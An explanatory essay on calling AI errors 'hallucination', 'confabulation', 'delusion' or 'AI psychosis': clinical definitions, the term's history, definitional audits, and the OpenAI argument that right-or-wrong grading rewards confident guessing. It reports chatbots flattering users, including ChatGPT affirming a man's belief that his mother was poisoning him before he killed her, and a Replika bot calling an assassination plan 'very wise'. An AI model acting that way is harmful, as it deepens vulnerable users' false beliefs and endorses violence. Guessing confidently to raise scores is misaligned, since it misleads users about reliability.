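# Hallucination, delusion and psychosis as words for AI failures, and how they shape public and policy understanding

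## What the clinical words mean, and what a metaphor carries with it

People often describe the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) with words from psychiatry and neurology. When a chatbot makes up a book or a court case, engineers and journalists say it "hallucinates", though some prefer "confabulates". When a person comes to believe after long conversations that a chatbot is a god or a lover, newspapers call it "AI psychosis". Writers use "delusional" both for a chatbot's answers and for the users who believe them. These words now also appear in policy documents and court papers. People dispute whether they mislead readers about the technology and whether they are unfair to patients with the symptoms.

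These words all had clinical meanings before people used them for AI. A clinical metaphor applies the word for a human symptom or disorder to a machine or its output. To judge one, it helps to know what the word means for a patient, and psychiatrists agree on that less than outsiders tend to assume.

### The four words in the clinic

A hallucination is a perception-like experience without the external stimulus that would normally cause it. *Schizophrenia Spectrum and Other Psychotic Disorders* (2023), a chapter in the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), adds that the experience is vivid, has the full force of a normal perception, and is outside the person's voluntary control. Voices are the most common kind in schizophrenia, but hearing voices while falling asleep or waking up is within the normal range. One first-person account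 in *Do delusions have and give meaning?* begins with the writer driving home from work and starting to hear many low voices inside their head, too blurred to make out, "like a radio between stations".

Specialists disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Questions on the Definition of Hallucinations* reports a survey in which 94 of 118 respondents (80%) accepted that a hallucination may lack the full force of normal perception. Agreement was slightly higher among verified experts, at 85%. Even this looser definition requires an experience and someone who has it.

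A delusion is a belief distinguished mostly by how the person holds it. The DSM-5 describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) reprints the case of a woman who was certain that a man loved her and that enemies were keeping them apart. Her proof was the messages she believed he sent her through car license plates and the color purple.

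The word "fixed" is fairly recent in definitions of delusion, and DSM-5 does not use it consistently. Its glossary still describes a delusion as a false belief that rests on incorrect inference. *Delusions in DSM 5*, by the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2013), points out that the chapter text, however, drops both requirements. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, defines a delusion as a belief that is either demonstrably untrue or not shared by others. The French terminology database CISMeF reproduces this definition in its entry *Delusion*.

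There is a good reason to drop falsity from the definition of delusion. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* gives the example of someone who firmly believes that the authorities are watching him, sees evidence of this in every trivial event, and by coincidence really is under surveillance. Most clinicians would presumably still call that a delusion.

But defining delusions by their fixedness has problems too. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) objects that definitions of this kind do not separate delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiratorial thinking, and that a real delusion can lack any one of the usual marks (certainty, incorrigibility, impossible content). The entry on delusion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that some delusions are untestable in practice, so it is unclear what would count as evidence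 against them. It also reports an argument that people with delusions can respond to evidence. Many delusions follow very strange experiences, which, as *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* notes, might themselves count as evidence. The DSM-5 chapter acknowledges that telling a delusion from a strongly held idea is sometimes difficult and depends partly on the person's degree of conviction.

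Still, resistance to evidence remains the best single guide to whether a belief is a delusion. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, observe that forming a belief at odds with the evidence is ordinary, since everyone makes errors of judgment. The person's persistence in the belief is what needs explaining. So someone can be wrong, even badly and confidently wrong, without being deluded.

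Confabulation is more a neurological term than a psychiatric one. It means giving a false account with no intent to deceive, often when memory fails. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, whose memory suffered after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months instead of 30 years. Asked how he could then have four children, he says they are adopted, which is also false, but he believes everything he says. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, patients like Henry feel strongly that they are right and resist correction.

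Most confabulations are also plausible. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had only come to the hospital to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG's symptoms and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Here too, some researchers make falsity part of the definition, while Bortolotti prefers to call confabulations ill-grounded, because someone without access to the relevant evidence could still be right by accident.

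Psychosis is the broadest of the four. Oxford Health's *Psychosis*, a page for the public from a British health service trust, describes it as losing some contact with reality, with hallucinations and delusions as the two main symptoms. The driver who heard voices had both, since they also felt that people at work could read their thoughts and that they could talk to these colleagues without opening their mouth. Psychosis is a state with many possible causes, including schizophrenia, severe mood disorders, drugs and multiple sclerosis. An episode may end within days.

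The word "psychosis" in "AI psychosis" has no single accepted clinical definition, as Olejnik, Prisco and colleagues (2026) note in *Psychosis in multiple sclerosis*. The two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5 and ICD-11, describe psychotic *disorders* but don't define psychosis itself. DSM-5 describes these disorders by abnormalities in one or more of five areas: delusions, hallucinations, disorganized thinking, disorganized or abnormal movement, and "negative" symptoms such as reduced emotional expression. Nielsen and Osler trace an older attempt at a definition to the 1980 edition of the DSM, which defined the adjective "psychotic" as gross impairment in "reality testing", the capacity to tell one's own wishes and imaginings from the outside world. They think this makes psychosis seem either wholly present or wholly absent, and they would rather describe it as a profound disconnection from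 the world a person shares with others.

### How fluent text comes to be false

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers first train the program to predict the next word across a huge body of writing, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nobody labels the statements in that writing true or false. The program learns patterns from the writing, so large models rarely misspell, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. The program can still produce a date, because dates often follow the words "was born on". When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three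 different dates, all wrong, through the same process that produces correct ones.

Later stages of training should remove such errors, but they do so only partly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade their models. Most tests count only correct answers, so a guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always earns nothing. OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Counting only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors. The researchers therefore propose deducting points for confident errors in the main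 tests that developers compete on. They repeated the case in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

### What a metaphor brings along

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. The writer usually has a few shared features in mind, but the reader may also apply to the target features of the source that the writer never intended.

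*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses "hallucination" for generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the material the program was working from. It justifies the word on the grounds that both are hard to catch, since a hallucination feels real although it is not, and the faulty text reads as fluent and natural although it is ungrounded. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but a hallucination may fool the patient who has it, whereas faulty text may fool the person reading it.

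Some writers deliberately carry over much more of the clinical meaning. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" because a language model has no senses and so cannot misperceive anything. Confabulation often goes with damage to the right half of the brain, which leaves a literal-minded and overconfident left half in charge. They suggest that a language model resembles that left half, that a human supervisor can do the work of the right half, and that future systems might link several specialized models much as the brain links its parts. They thus draw a cause, a remedy and a research program from the comparison with a patient. Human supervision of medical AI may well be wise, but a language model has no hemispheres, so the argument for supervision has to rest on how often the model errs and how much harm its errors do. Smith and colleagues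 acknowledge the risk of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental states or traits to something that is not human.

Non-clinical metaphors also imply a cause, a responsible party and a remedy. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who guesses on a hard exam, which implies a cause (the marking scheme), a responsible party (whoever sets the exam) and a remedy (negative marking). Independent evidence supports the part of the comparison that matters, since developers do grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

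In a hypothetical example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and files a brief that cites a judgment no court ever issued. Four reporters cover the story, and each uses a different word for the citation.

| Word | Cause a reader may infer | Who seems responsible | What would seem to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A disturbance inside the machine, which nobody chose | The machine, or nobody; the lawyer looks like a bystander | Something like treatment, until the machine is well |
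| Bug | A mistake in particular lines of code | The programmer | A patch, after which the problem is gone |
| Fabrication | Somebody made the case up, perhaps to deceive | The machine as liar, or the lawyer who signed the brief | Exposure, punishment, checks on honesty |
| Defect | A fault in the product as the company sold it | The manufacturer | Redesign, recall, warnings, compensation |

All four reporters have the facts right, but their readers could come away blaming different people. Each word also fits the way the program works imperfectly. "Bug" suggests a faulty line of code, and there need not be one. "Hallucination" suggests an abnormal episode, but the program did what it always does. "Fabrication" accurately describes the made-up text but easily implies intent. "Defect" places the cause in design and training, which is roughly right, but it assumes the product failed to meet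 a standard, which is what the two sides in a lawsuit would dispute. Only "fabrication" can be read as pointing to the lawyer who never looked the case up. Readers could draw these inferences, but it would take experiments to find out whether they do.

### Output, belief and exchange

Much confusion comes from using the same words for the machine's output, the user's belief and the exchange between them. A case that Nielsen and Osler cite from press reports involves all three. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive, believed that his mother was poisoning him, and ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed the belief. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself.

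When a model such as ChatGPT makes a statement that is untrue or that its source does not support, a neutral name for the statement is *false output*, and any clinical word for it is a metaphor.

The belief was Soelberg's, and "delusion" is literal when applied to a person, because a clinician can ask whether evidence would change the belief. An *AI-associated delusion* is a user's delusional belief that developed or grew in conversation with a chatbot, whatever caused it. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with heavy chatbot use. Its critics think it groups together too many different conditions.

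The exchange between user and chatbot is harder to describe because it belongs to neither alone. In a *delusional spiral*, the two raise each other's apparent confidence in an unfounded belief over a long conversation. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate, can drive this. Nielsen and Osler think the exchange is what is really new. They worry that a user may still feel grounded in a shared reality while the conversation draws them into an increasingly private one, and they think this can happen without any delusional belief.

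False output and delusion can also occur separately. The lawyer in the invented case believed a false output, but would presumably stop believing it once the judge failed to find the judgment. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika companion chatbot that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied that the plan was "very wise". The reply was appalling, but it contained no date or citation that a fact-checker could correct.

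## How "hallucination" came to name false AI text

Computer scientists used the word "hallucination" for decades before most people heard it applied to a chatbot, and at first they used it for something they wanted a program to do. Accounts of its origin conflict. Some trace its use in AI to a computer vision paper from 2000 or a newspaper column from 2023, but the word was in use before either. Others credit a 2015 blog post with first applying it to text, though at least one other source has a competing claim.

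### A goal for image programs

Ji and colleagues credit the first use to Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper *Hallucinating Faces* (2000) presented a program that enlarges faces in surveillance footage, which are often too small to recognize. It could combine a few images of 12 by 16 pixels, in which a face is barely detectable, into one of 96 by 128. Because the footage lacks most of the detail in the larger image, the program took it from a collection of sharp photographs. For each pixel, it searched the collection for the face that looked most like the blurry one at that spot and used that face's fine detail. It then computed the image that best fitted both this detail and the original. Baker and Kanade wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated".

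Baker and Kanade tried the program on photographs of 100 people, enlarging each one fourfold in height and width. Once it had about 5,000 examples to draw on, it almost never did worse than a standard method that smooths between pixels. But on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly of outdoor scenes, it did worse than smoothing, presumably because it was filling in landscapes with bits of face. They acknowledged that the process added no new information, but thought it would still help human viewers, who would be "much more confident" about whether they had seen the person before. People worry about a chatbot's fluent mistakes for the same reason, because they add confidence without adding information, so the old and new senses of "hallucination" are closer than they look.

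The usual date is slightly late for this work and much too late for the word. A technical report with the same title, *Hallucinating Faces* (1999), came out the previous September. In September 1985, Eric Mjolsness had submitted a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology titled *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986). The thesis describes a simulated neural network that generates fingerprint-like patterns of stripes. The aim was a network that would settle only into clean patterns, so that someone could give it a noisy print and get back the matching clean one. One section is titled "A Hallucinating Network". Older examples may exist, but the word was in use at least 14 years before the date that Ji and colleagues give.

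Researchers still use the word in this useful sense. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) had to exclude papers on "face hallucination" from the search for *AI Hallucinations*, their review of how researchers define the term, and the biochemist David Baker's laboratory has used the word for designing new proteins. By the late 2010s, though, some vision researchers were also using it to criticize programs that detected objects that were not in the picture or mentioned them in a caption.

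### From pictures to text

In the 2015 blog post, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy shared samples from a small neural network he had trained on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia to predict one character at a time. The output was mostly gibberish in a convincing Wikipedia format. Karpathy remarked that a yahoo.com address in the text did not exist and that the model had "hallucinated" it. Later in the post, he used the word again for a page of fake algebraic geometry. His tone was clearly playful, and nobody was likely to mistake either sample for the real thing.

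Karpathy's post is often credited with bringing the word to text. It is an early and clear example, but some histories trace the word in machine translation back to a 2008 article by Yonggang Deng and William Byrne about older statistical systems. Another possible source is a 2015 paper by Vinyals and Le, from the same year as the post. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), which describes a competition to detect hallucinations, cites that paper when it introduces the term. But the citing sentence describes output that is unfaithful to the input, "commonly referred to" as hallucination, so the citation may support the description of the fault rather than the use of the word.

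Researchers in machine translation and summarization then gave the word a more definite meaning: fluent output that has little to do with the text the program was given to translate or shorten. Maleki and colleagues quote a 2017 paper by Koehn and Knowles, who observed that neural translation was often fluent but "entirely unrelated to the input". Google researchers adopted "hallucination" for the same fault around then.

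Ji and colleagues surveyed this work in 2022. They defined hallucination as nonsensical or unfaithful text, which they called the most inclusive and standard definition. They divided hallucinations into *intrinsic* ones, which contradict the source, and *extrinsic* ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. One of their examples is a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday". Translating it as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is an intrinsic hallucination, while adding that Michael went happily and with a friend is an extrinsic one.

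Even within translation, researchers used the word inconsistently. Ji and colleagues report that most papers in that field use it only for translations completely disconnected from the original. By that test, neither bookstore sentence would seem to count, since both are still about going, or not going, to the bookstore.

### Unfaithful or untrue

A sentence can depart from its source and still be true. Ji and colleagues therefore separate *faithfulness* (consistency with the source) from *factuality* (accuracy about the world). They took the distinction from a 2020 paper on summarization by Maynez and colleagues. Other researchers had used "fact" to mean whatever the source contains, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness.

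One of the survey's own examples shows how far apart the two can come. A short news text reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after "the initial outbreak in 2014". The year of approval is right, but the first recorded Ebola outbreaks were in 1976. (The writer presumably had the West African epidemic in mind.) Suppose that two programs summarize this text, and each writes one sentence about the outbreak:

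- "The first recorded Ebola outbreaks were in 1976." This is true, but it is unfaithful, because it contradicts the text.
- "The initial Ebola outbreak was in 2014." This is faithful, but it is false.

The 2022 definition counts the true sentence as a hallucination but not the false one. This distinction is useful to a doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's notes and needs to know what they contain, mistakes included. A program that silently corrects those mistakes could also get a correction wrong without the doctor noticing. Ji and colleagues accept that an extrinsic hallucination may be accurate and even helpful as background, but say most researchers still treat it with caution because nobody can check it against the source. They also count it as a hallucination when a model reproduces someone's real email address from its training text, since the address was not in the input.

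If someone asks a chatbot when Ebola first broke out and attaches no article, the verdicts are reversed. The answer can only be checked against the world, so "1976" is correct and "2014" is what most people would now call a hallucination. This change of task probably explains much of the change in meaning. Ji and colleagues already saw this shift in question-answering programs, where researchers treated world knowledge as the "source". They added that this research was at an early stage and had no standard definition yet.

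Both senses of the word, "unfaithful to a source" and "false", seem to have been in use from early on. Karpathy's network had no source text, and its web address was wrong because it did not exist, which is much the same fault as a chatbot's invented court case. The source-based sense dominated while most of the research was about translation and summaries. By July 2021 the technology company Meta was warning that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it defined, without mentioning a source, as "confident statements that are not true".

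### The word becomes public

Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination written outside computer science before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. After the release, researchers in medicine and many other fields began writing their own.

The press took up the word in early 2023. Meta had already used it in its 2021 warning. Meta also put a notice on Galactica, a model for scientific writing that it released two weeks before ChatGPT, warning that language models are "prone to hallucinate text". Some accounts mistakenly credit the journalist Kevin Roose with first applying the word to chatbots, in a February 2023 *New York Times* column about an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing. Roose may well have introduced many readers to it.

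The word's meaning continued to widen. In May 2023 OpenAI's researchers wrote of a model's tendency to "invent facts in moments of uncertainty", and also used "hallucinations" for a model's logical mistakes. This was arguably a third sense, because a model can make a faulty step in a calculation without inventing a fact or neglecting a source.

By the end of 2023, both Cambridge Dictionary and Dictionary.com had chosen "hallucinate" as their word of the year, and Cambridge had added the AI sense to its definition. Maleki and colleagues report that searches for the word on Dictionary.com had risen by 46% over the year. The rise is consistent with the term spreading to the general public, but some people may have been looking up the older sense. The press articles that Maleki and colleagues examined were mainly interviews with the heads of large technology companies about their plans to prevent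 hallucinations, so many readers probably learned the term from the companies selling the technology. The word also kept its clinical sense, and LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that it now carries its technical and everyday meanings at once.

### Two audits of usage

Two groups of researchers studied how much the definitions varied. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases, from medical indexes such as PubMed to general ones such as Google Scholar, for English-language records from January 2013 to the start of October 2023. The search returned 3,753 records, which they read for definitions of "hallucination" as applied to language models. They kept 333 that gave a definition, either the writers' own or one taken from another paper.

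The review is better evidence of how varied the definitions of "hallucination" are than of how common they are. Its numbers don't show that fewer than one paper in ten defines the word, because a search for "artificial intelligence" and "hallucination" also finds papers on using AI to study patients who hear voices. The total also adds up the hits from each database, so a paper that several databases index would count several times. Google Scholar alone returned about 17,000 records, which the reviewers cut to 89 by requiring exact phrases.

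The definitions varied a lot. For translation alone, the reviewers found "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". These describe different failures, since an inadequate translation may leave out half of a sentence, while an irrelevant one has nothing to do with the original. Across fields, hallucination could mean anything from a departure from established knowledge to plain nonsense. The reviewers extracted the key points for each field with ChatGPT, which can itself produce false text, but anyone can check its summaries against the 333 definitions in their appendix. They concluded that no consistent definition existed, and they listed about a dozen rival terms that other researchers had suggested.

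The other audit, by Venkit and colleagues (2024), covered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They examined 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for chatbot users, they too found inconsistent definitions, and also that researchers define the term differently from how the people affected experience the errors. The second finding matters more for public understanding, because even if NLP researchers all agreed on a definition, a user given a made-up reference might still mean something else by the word.

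Venkit and colleagues also asked what people would call the errors instead. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 40.46% preferring "fabrication", but don't give the number of people or answers behind it. It cannot be a simple share of the 171 practitioners, because 69 of them would be 40.35% and 70 would be 40.94%. Perhaps respondents could choose more than one word and the percentage is of answers. Either way, the figure is short of a majority and is weak evidence that the field is ready to switch.

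### No convergence by 2026

The definitions still haven't settled after several years of complaints. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* found "minimal consensus" on how to apply the concept and attributed this partly to the variety of tasks. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a broad survey of the research, responded to the variety by proposing another working definition, which draws parallels with the medical one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* says the literature has produced "increasingly precise accounts" of what hallucination is, but still calls the term a contested construct. Both can be true because each group can define the word precisely and still disagree with other groups.

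In the most recent count, Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers about text, all with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating a model's uncertainty. The researchers also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four had done so in their own work. The sample is small, and those who replied may care about definitions more than most, which would make the gap between their views and their practice more striking.

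Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, to test whether the distinction matters in practice. The detection methods flagged confident errors less often than answers that included expressions of doubt. A tool advertised as a hallucination detector may therefore mostly catch answers that already include a warning.

Their remedy is a stricter definition, under which a hallucination is a confident incorrect response. To apply it, they take a question that the model has failed to answer correctly and ask it again in other ways, changing the wording, the instructions and the settings that control randomness, but without adding any hints. They then sort the question into one of three groups:

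- If any version gets the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a well-known trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.
- If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a *confabulation*.
- If every version fails but the model expresses doubt at least once, they do not count it as a hallucination.

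The labels are fairly stable after about ten rewordings. More rewordings can still change a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but not the reverse, because they can't undo a correct answer already given. The measured rate of confabulation is therefore an upper limit.

This definition is clearer than most earlier ones, but its formal version classifies some cases differently from the one-line version. The chatbot that gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai would count as confabulating if every other wording of the question also produced a confident wrong date. If one rewording produced "I'm not sure" and none produced the right date, the case would not count as a hallucination, even though the chatbot's first answer was confident and false. Conversely, a model that first answers "I don't know" and then gives the right date when the question is reworded has stated nothing false,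 but the formal definition counts this as a semantic illusion, a kind of hallucination.

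## Does "hallucination" misdescribe what the machine does?

Researchers who disagree about which errors count as hallucinations can still agree that the word is a poor one. Its critics mostly object to how it portrays the machine. They argue that a language model perceives nothing, that it has no mind, that its errors are not lapses from a healthier state, and that the word excuses the developer. Critics often make these objections together, but some are stronger than others, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

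### Perception

In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs the Center for Humanities Computing at Aarhus University, published *False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations*. They found the term "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatizing, according to the center's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The term is imprecise, on this argument, because hallucinations are perception-like experiences and a language model has no senses, so it cannot perceive anything, accurately or not.

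For a model that handles only text, both premises are hard to dispute. In *Just noise in the neurons* (2025), Chris von Csefalvay of the technology company HCLTech calls the usage a category error. He adds that hallucinating means sensing something that isn't there, and that for a language model there is no "there" in the first place. Even OpenAI's researchers, who use the word in their titles, accept the point. Kalai and colleagues write that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

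The second premise looks weaker for models that take in images or sound. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, an evaluation published in 2026, tested several models on X-ray, CT and MRI scans. The models described findings that were not in the scan in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments, but mistook the type of scan or the part of the body in only 4.6%. These were older models (Google's was Gemini 2.0), so the rates are probably out of date. Still, the models mostly identified the kind of image correctly and then reported something that wasn't in it, which is at least closer to a hallucination than getting someone's birthday wrong.

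Speech recognition comes closer still. Whisper, an OpenAI program that turns speech into text, sometimes writes down words when nobody has spoken. A group of Dutch researchers in psychiatry and neuroscience, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, compare these errors with the voices that patients hear and find several likenesses:

- Of Whisper's invented passages, 38% contain explicit harm, such as violence, sexual innuendo or offensive stereotypes. Patients' voices are often abusive or threatening.
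- Whisper may repeat a word or phrase endlessly, and patients' voices also tend to repeat themselves.
- Whisper sometimes produces another language when the user has specified English, and bilingual patients may hear voices in either language.
- Whisper invents more when there is silence or unclear speech. People who hear voices are also more likely to make out words in ambiguous sounds, and the odds of hallucinating rise by about 2% for each decibel of hearing loss. (That compounds to roughly 80% for a loss of 30 decibels.)

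The last likeness is the most interesting because it suggests that both errors arise when the signal is weak and expectations fill the gap. The others may be coincidental. Whisper's violent content comes from patterns in its training data, as de Boer and colleagues acknowledge, while a patient's voices often reflect the patient's own concerns. The researchers also say that Whisper doesn't hear anything and that the likeness is "functional rather than experiential".

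This is a respectable defence of the word, but only for some of its uses. De Boer and colleagues themselves think that a chatbot's errors involve no perception and that "confabulation" describes them better. The likeness to hearing voices supports calling Whisper's errors hallucinations, and perhaps those of the image readers, but gives little support to using the word for chatbots' errors, which is the use most people know.

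A more general defence is that words lose their original associations when they become technical terms. People don't mistake a computer virus for a biological one. "Hallucination" has arguably lost its clinical associations too, at least among theorists. *Innovation* (2026) defines a "fact" mathematically as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if it gives any probability to a statement outside that set. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The definition doesn't depend on a perceiver or on the ordinary notion of truth, so the clinical meaning seems unlikely to mislead anyone who works with it.

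However, the word has lost its old meaning without gaining an agreed new one, even in medical imaging, where both senses matter. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* finds some contradictory definitions in that field. Readers who know that the word isn't literal may therefore still not know what it means.

The perception argument is sound, but it proves only that "hallucination" is a metaphor, which hardly anyone denies. That is a reason to avoid the word only if the metaphor leads readers to false conclusions. They might conclude, for example, that better input would fix the fault. This is partly true for Whisper, since a clearer recording helps, but false for a chatbot that produces a stranger's birthday, because the question was already clear and the model had no reliable way to get the date.

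### Mind

The argument from mind is that a hallucination has to happen to someone, to whom things seem a certain way. A language model contains no such person, or at least there is no good reason to believe it does, so the word suggests a mind where there is none. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) made an early public version of this case. It objected that a language model has neither sense impressions nor beliefs in the conventional sense, and that language suggesting otherwise encourages people to think AI works much like a brain. Von Csefalvay argues that attributing human flaws to a machine also attributes to it the human faculties that have those flaws.

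The argument about consciousness is separate from the one about perception. Even if a text-only model were conscious, it would have no eyes or ears, so the wrong birthdays it gives would not be failed perceptions.

Experts widely accept the premise that existing AI systems have no subjective experience, but many AI researchers expect that to change eventually. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) report two surveys on the question in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. In the first, from 2020, 82% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 3% accepted or leaned towards it. That survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's models. In the more recent survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70%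 by 2100.

Researchers also have no agreed theory of consciousness that could settle the matter. On functionalist theories, consciousness depends on how a system is organized, so the right kind of computer could have it. On biological theories, it may depend on features of living bodies, such as metabolism. A critic of the word "hallucination" doesn't need to choose between these theories to object that a technical term shouldn't imply a claim about consciousness that nobody can support.

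The word "hallucination" may not imply that a model has a mind. Von Csefalvay observes that people who talk comfortably about AI hallucinations would delete a model without moral qualms, and concludes that they are inconsistent. A simpler explanation is that they never meant to attribute a mind to the model. People often speak this way about machines. Freire and colleagues recall the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that "wants" to protect its queen. That description helps predict the program's next move without committing the speaker to any claim about its inner life.

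LaCroix and colleagues are among the word's sharpest critics, but they supply more evidence that speakers understand the AI sense. They point out that someone can say, without explaining anything, that large language models (LLMs) hallucinate, whereas someone who wants to deny it has to give a good deal of background first. A person who simply says "LLMs do not hallucinate" will sound mistaken about the facts, because listeners take the technical sense as the default.

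People who understand the technical sense of "hallucination" can still be influenced by the ordinary one. Freire and colleagues report that many users attribute some degree of consciousness to language models, and that this attribution increases with use. But the word "hallucination" seems unlikely to be the main cause. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. A program that writes "I", remembers a user's earlier remarks and expresses sympathy provides many cues that encourage this tendency. Most users probably encounter the word "hallucination" only occasionally, mainly in warnings not to trust the program.

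The argument also applies to many other words. LaCroix and colleagues recall that in the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, and suggested names like G0034 instead. The programmer would then have to convince people that G0034 had something to do with understanding. "Reasoning" and "thinking", which companies now use for a model's intermediate text, seem better targets for this complaint than "hallucination", since they name apparent successes that a reader might take at face value. The mind argument is right about present machines, as far as anyone can tell, but it is the weakest of the four arguments against the word "hallucination".

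### Exception

A chatbot produces true and false statements by the same process. Von Csefalvay notes that a model can produce a falsehood even when its code contains no mistake, its hardware works and its training went as planned. A person who hallucinates, however, usually perceives the world well enough at other times, so calling a chatbot's error a hallucination suggests that it too has a normal state, in which it is in touch with the facts, and an abnormal one, in which it is not.

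Kalai and colleagues provide the main support for this argument by explaining why a model that is working properly should be expected to make such errors. Their explanation has two parts, one for each of two stages of training.

The first part concerns the "base model", which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Suppose that someone has to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues show how to use any language model for this job: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove a relation between the model's errors as a writer and its errors as a sorter:

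error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of invalid ones) − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at that threshold, and ordinary training tends to make it small. The middle term is also small for facts like birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must also write false ones, even if its training text contains no errors.

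In a simplified setting, the researchers can estimate how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, because the text mentions both many times. We would therefore expect a model that has learned its training text well to give a false date for an obscure person and a true one for Einstein.

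The second part explains that later training doesn't remove these errors because the usual grading rewards guesses. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

Now suppose that the test also deducts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for answering becomes

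p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) is greater than t(1 − p), or p − pt > t − pt. Adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer only if it is more than t likely to be right. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and so does the later version in *Nature*.)

| Chance of being right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, 3 points off per error |
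|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| Any, but the model abstains | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. A model doesn't have to want points for this grading to affect it, because developers use test scores to choose between training data, methods and finished models, and they tend to keep whatever raises the scores.

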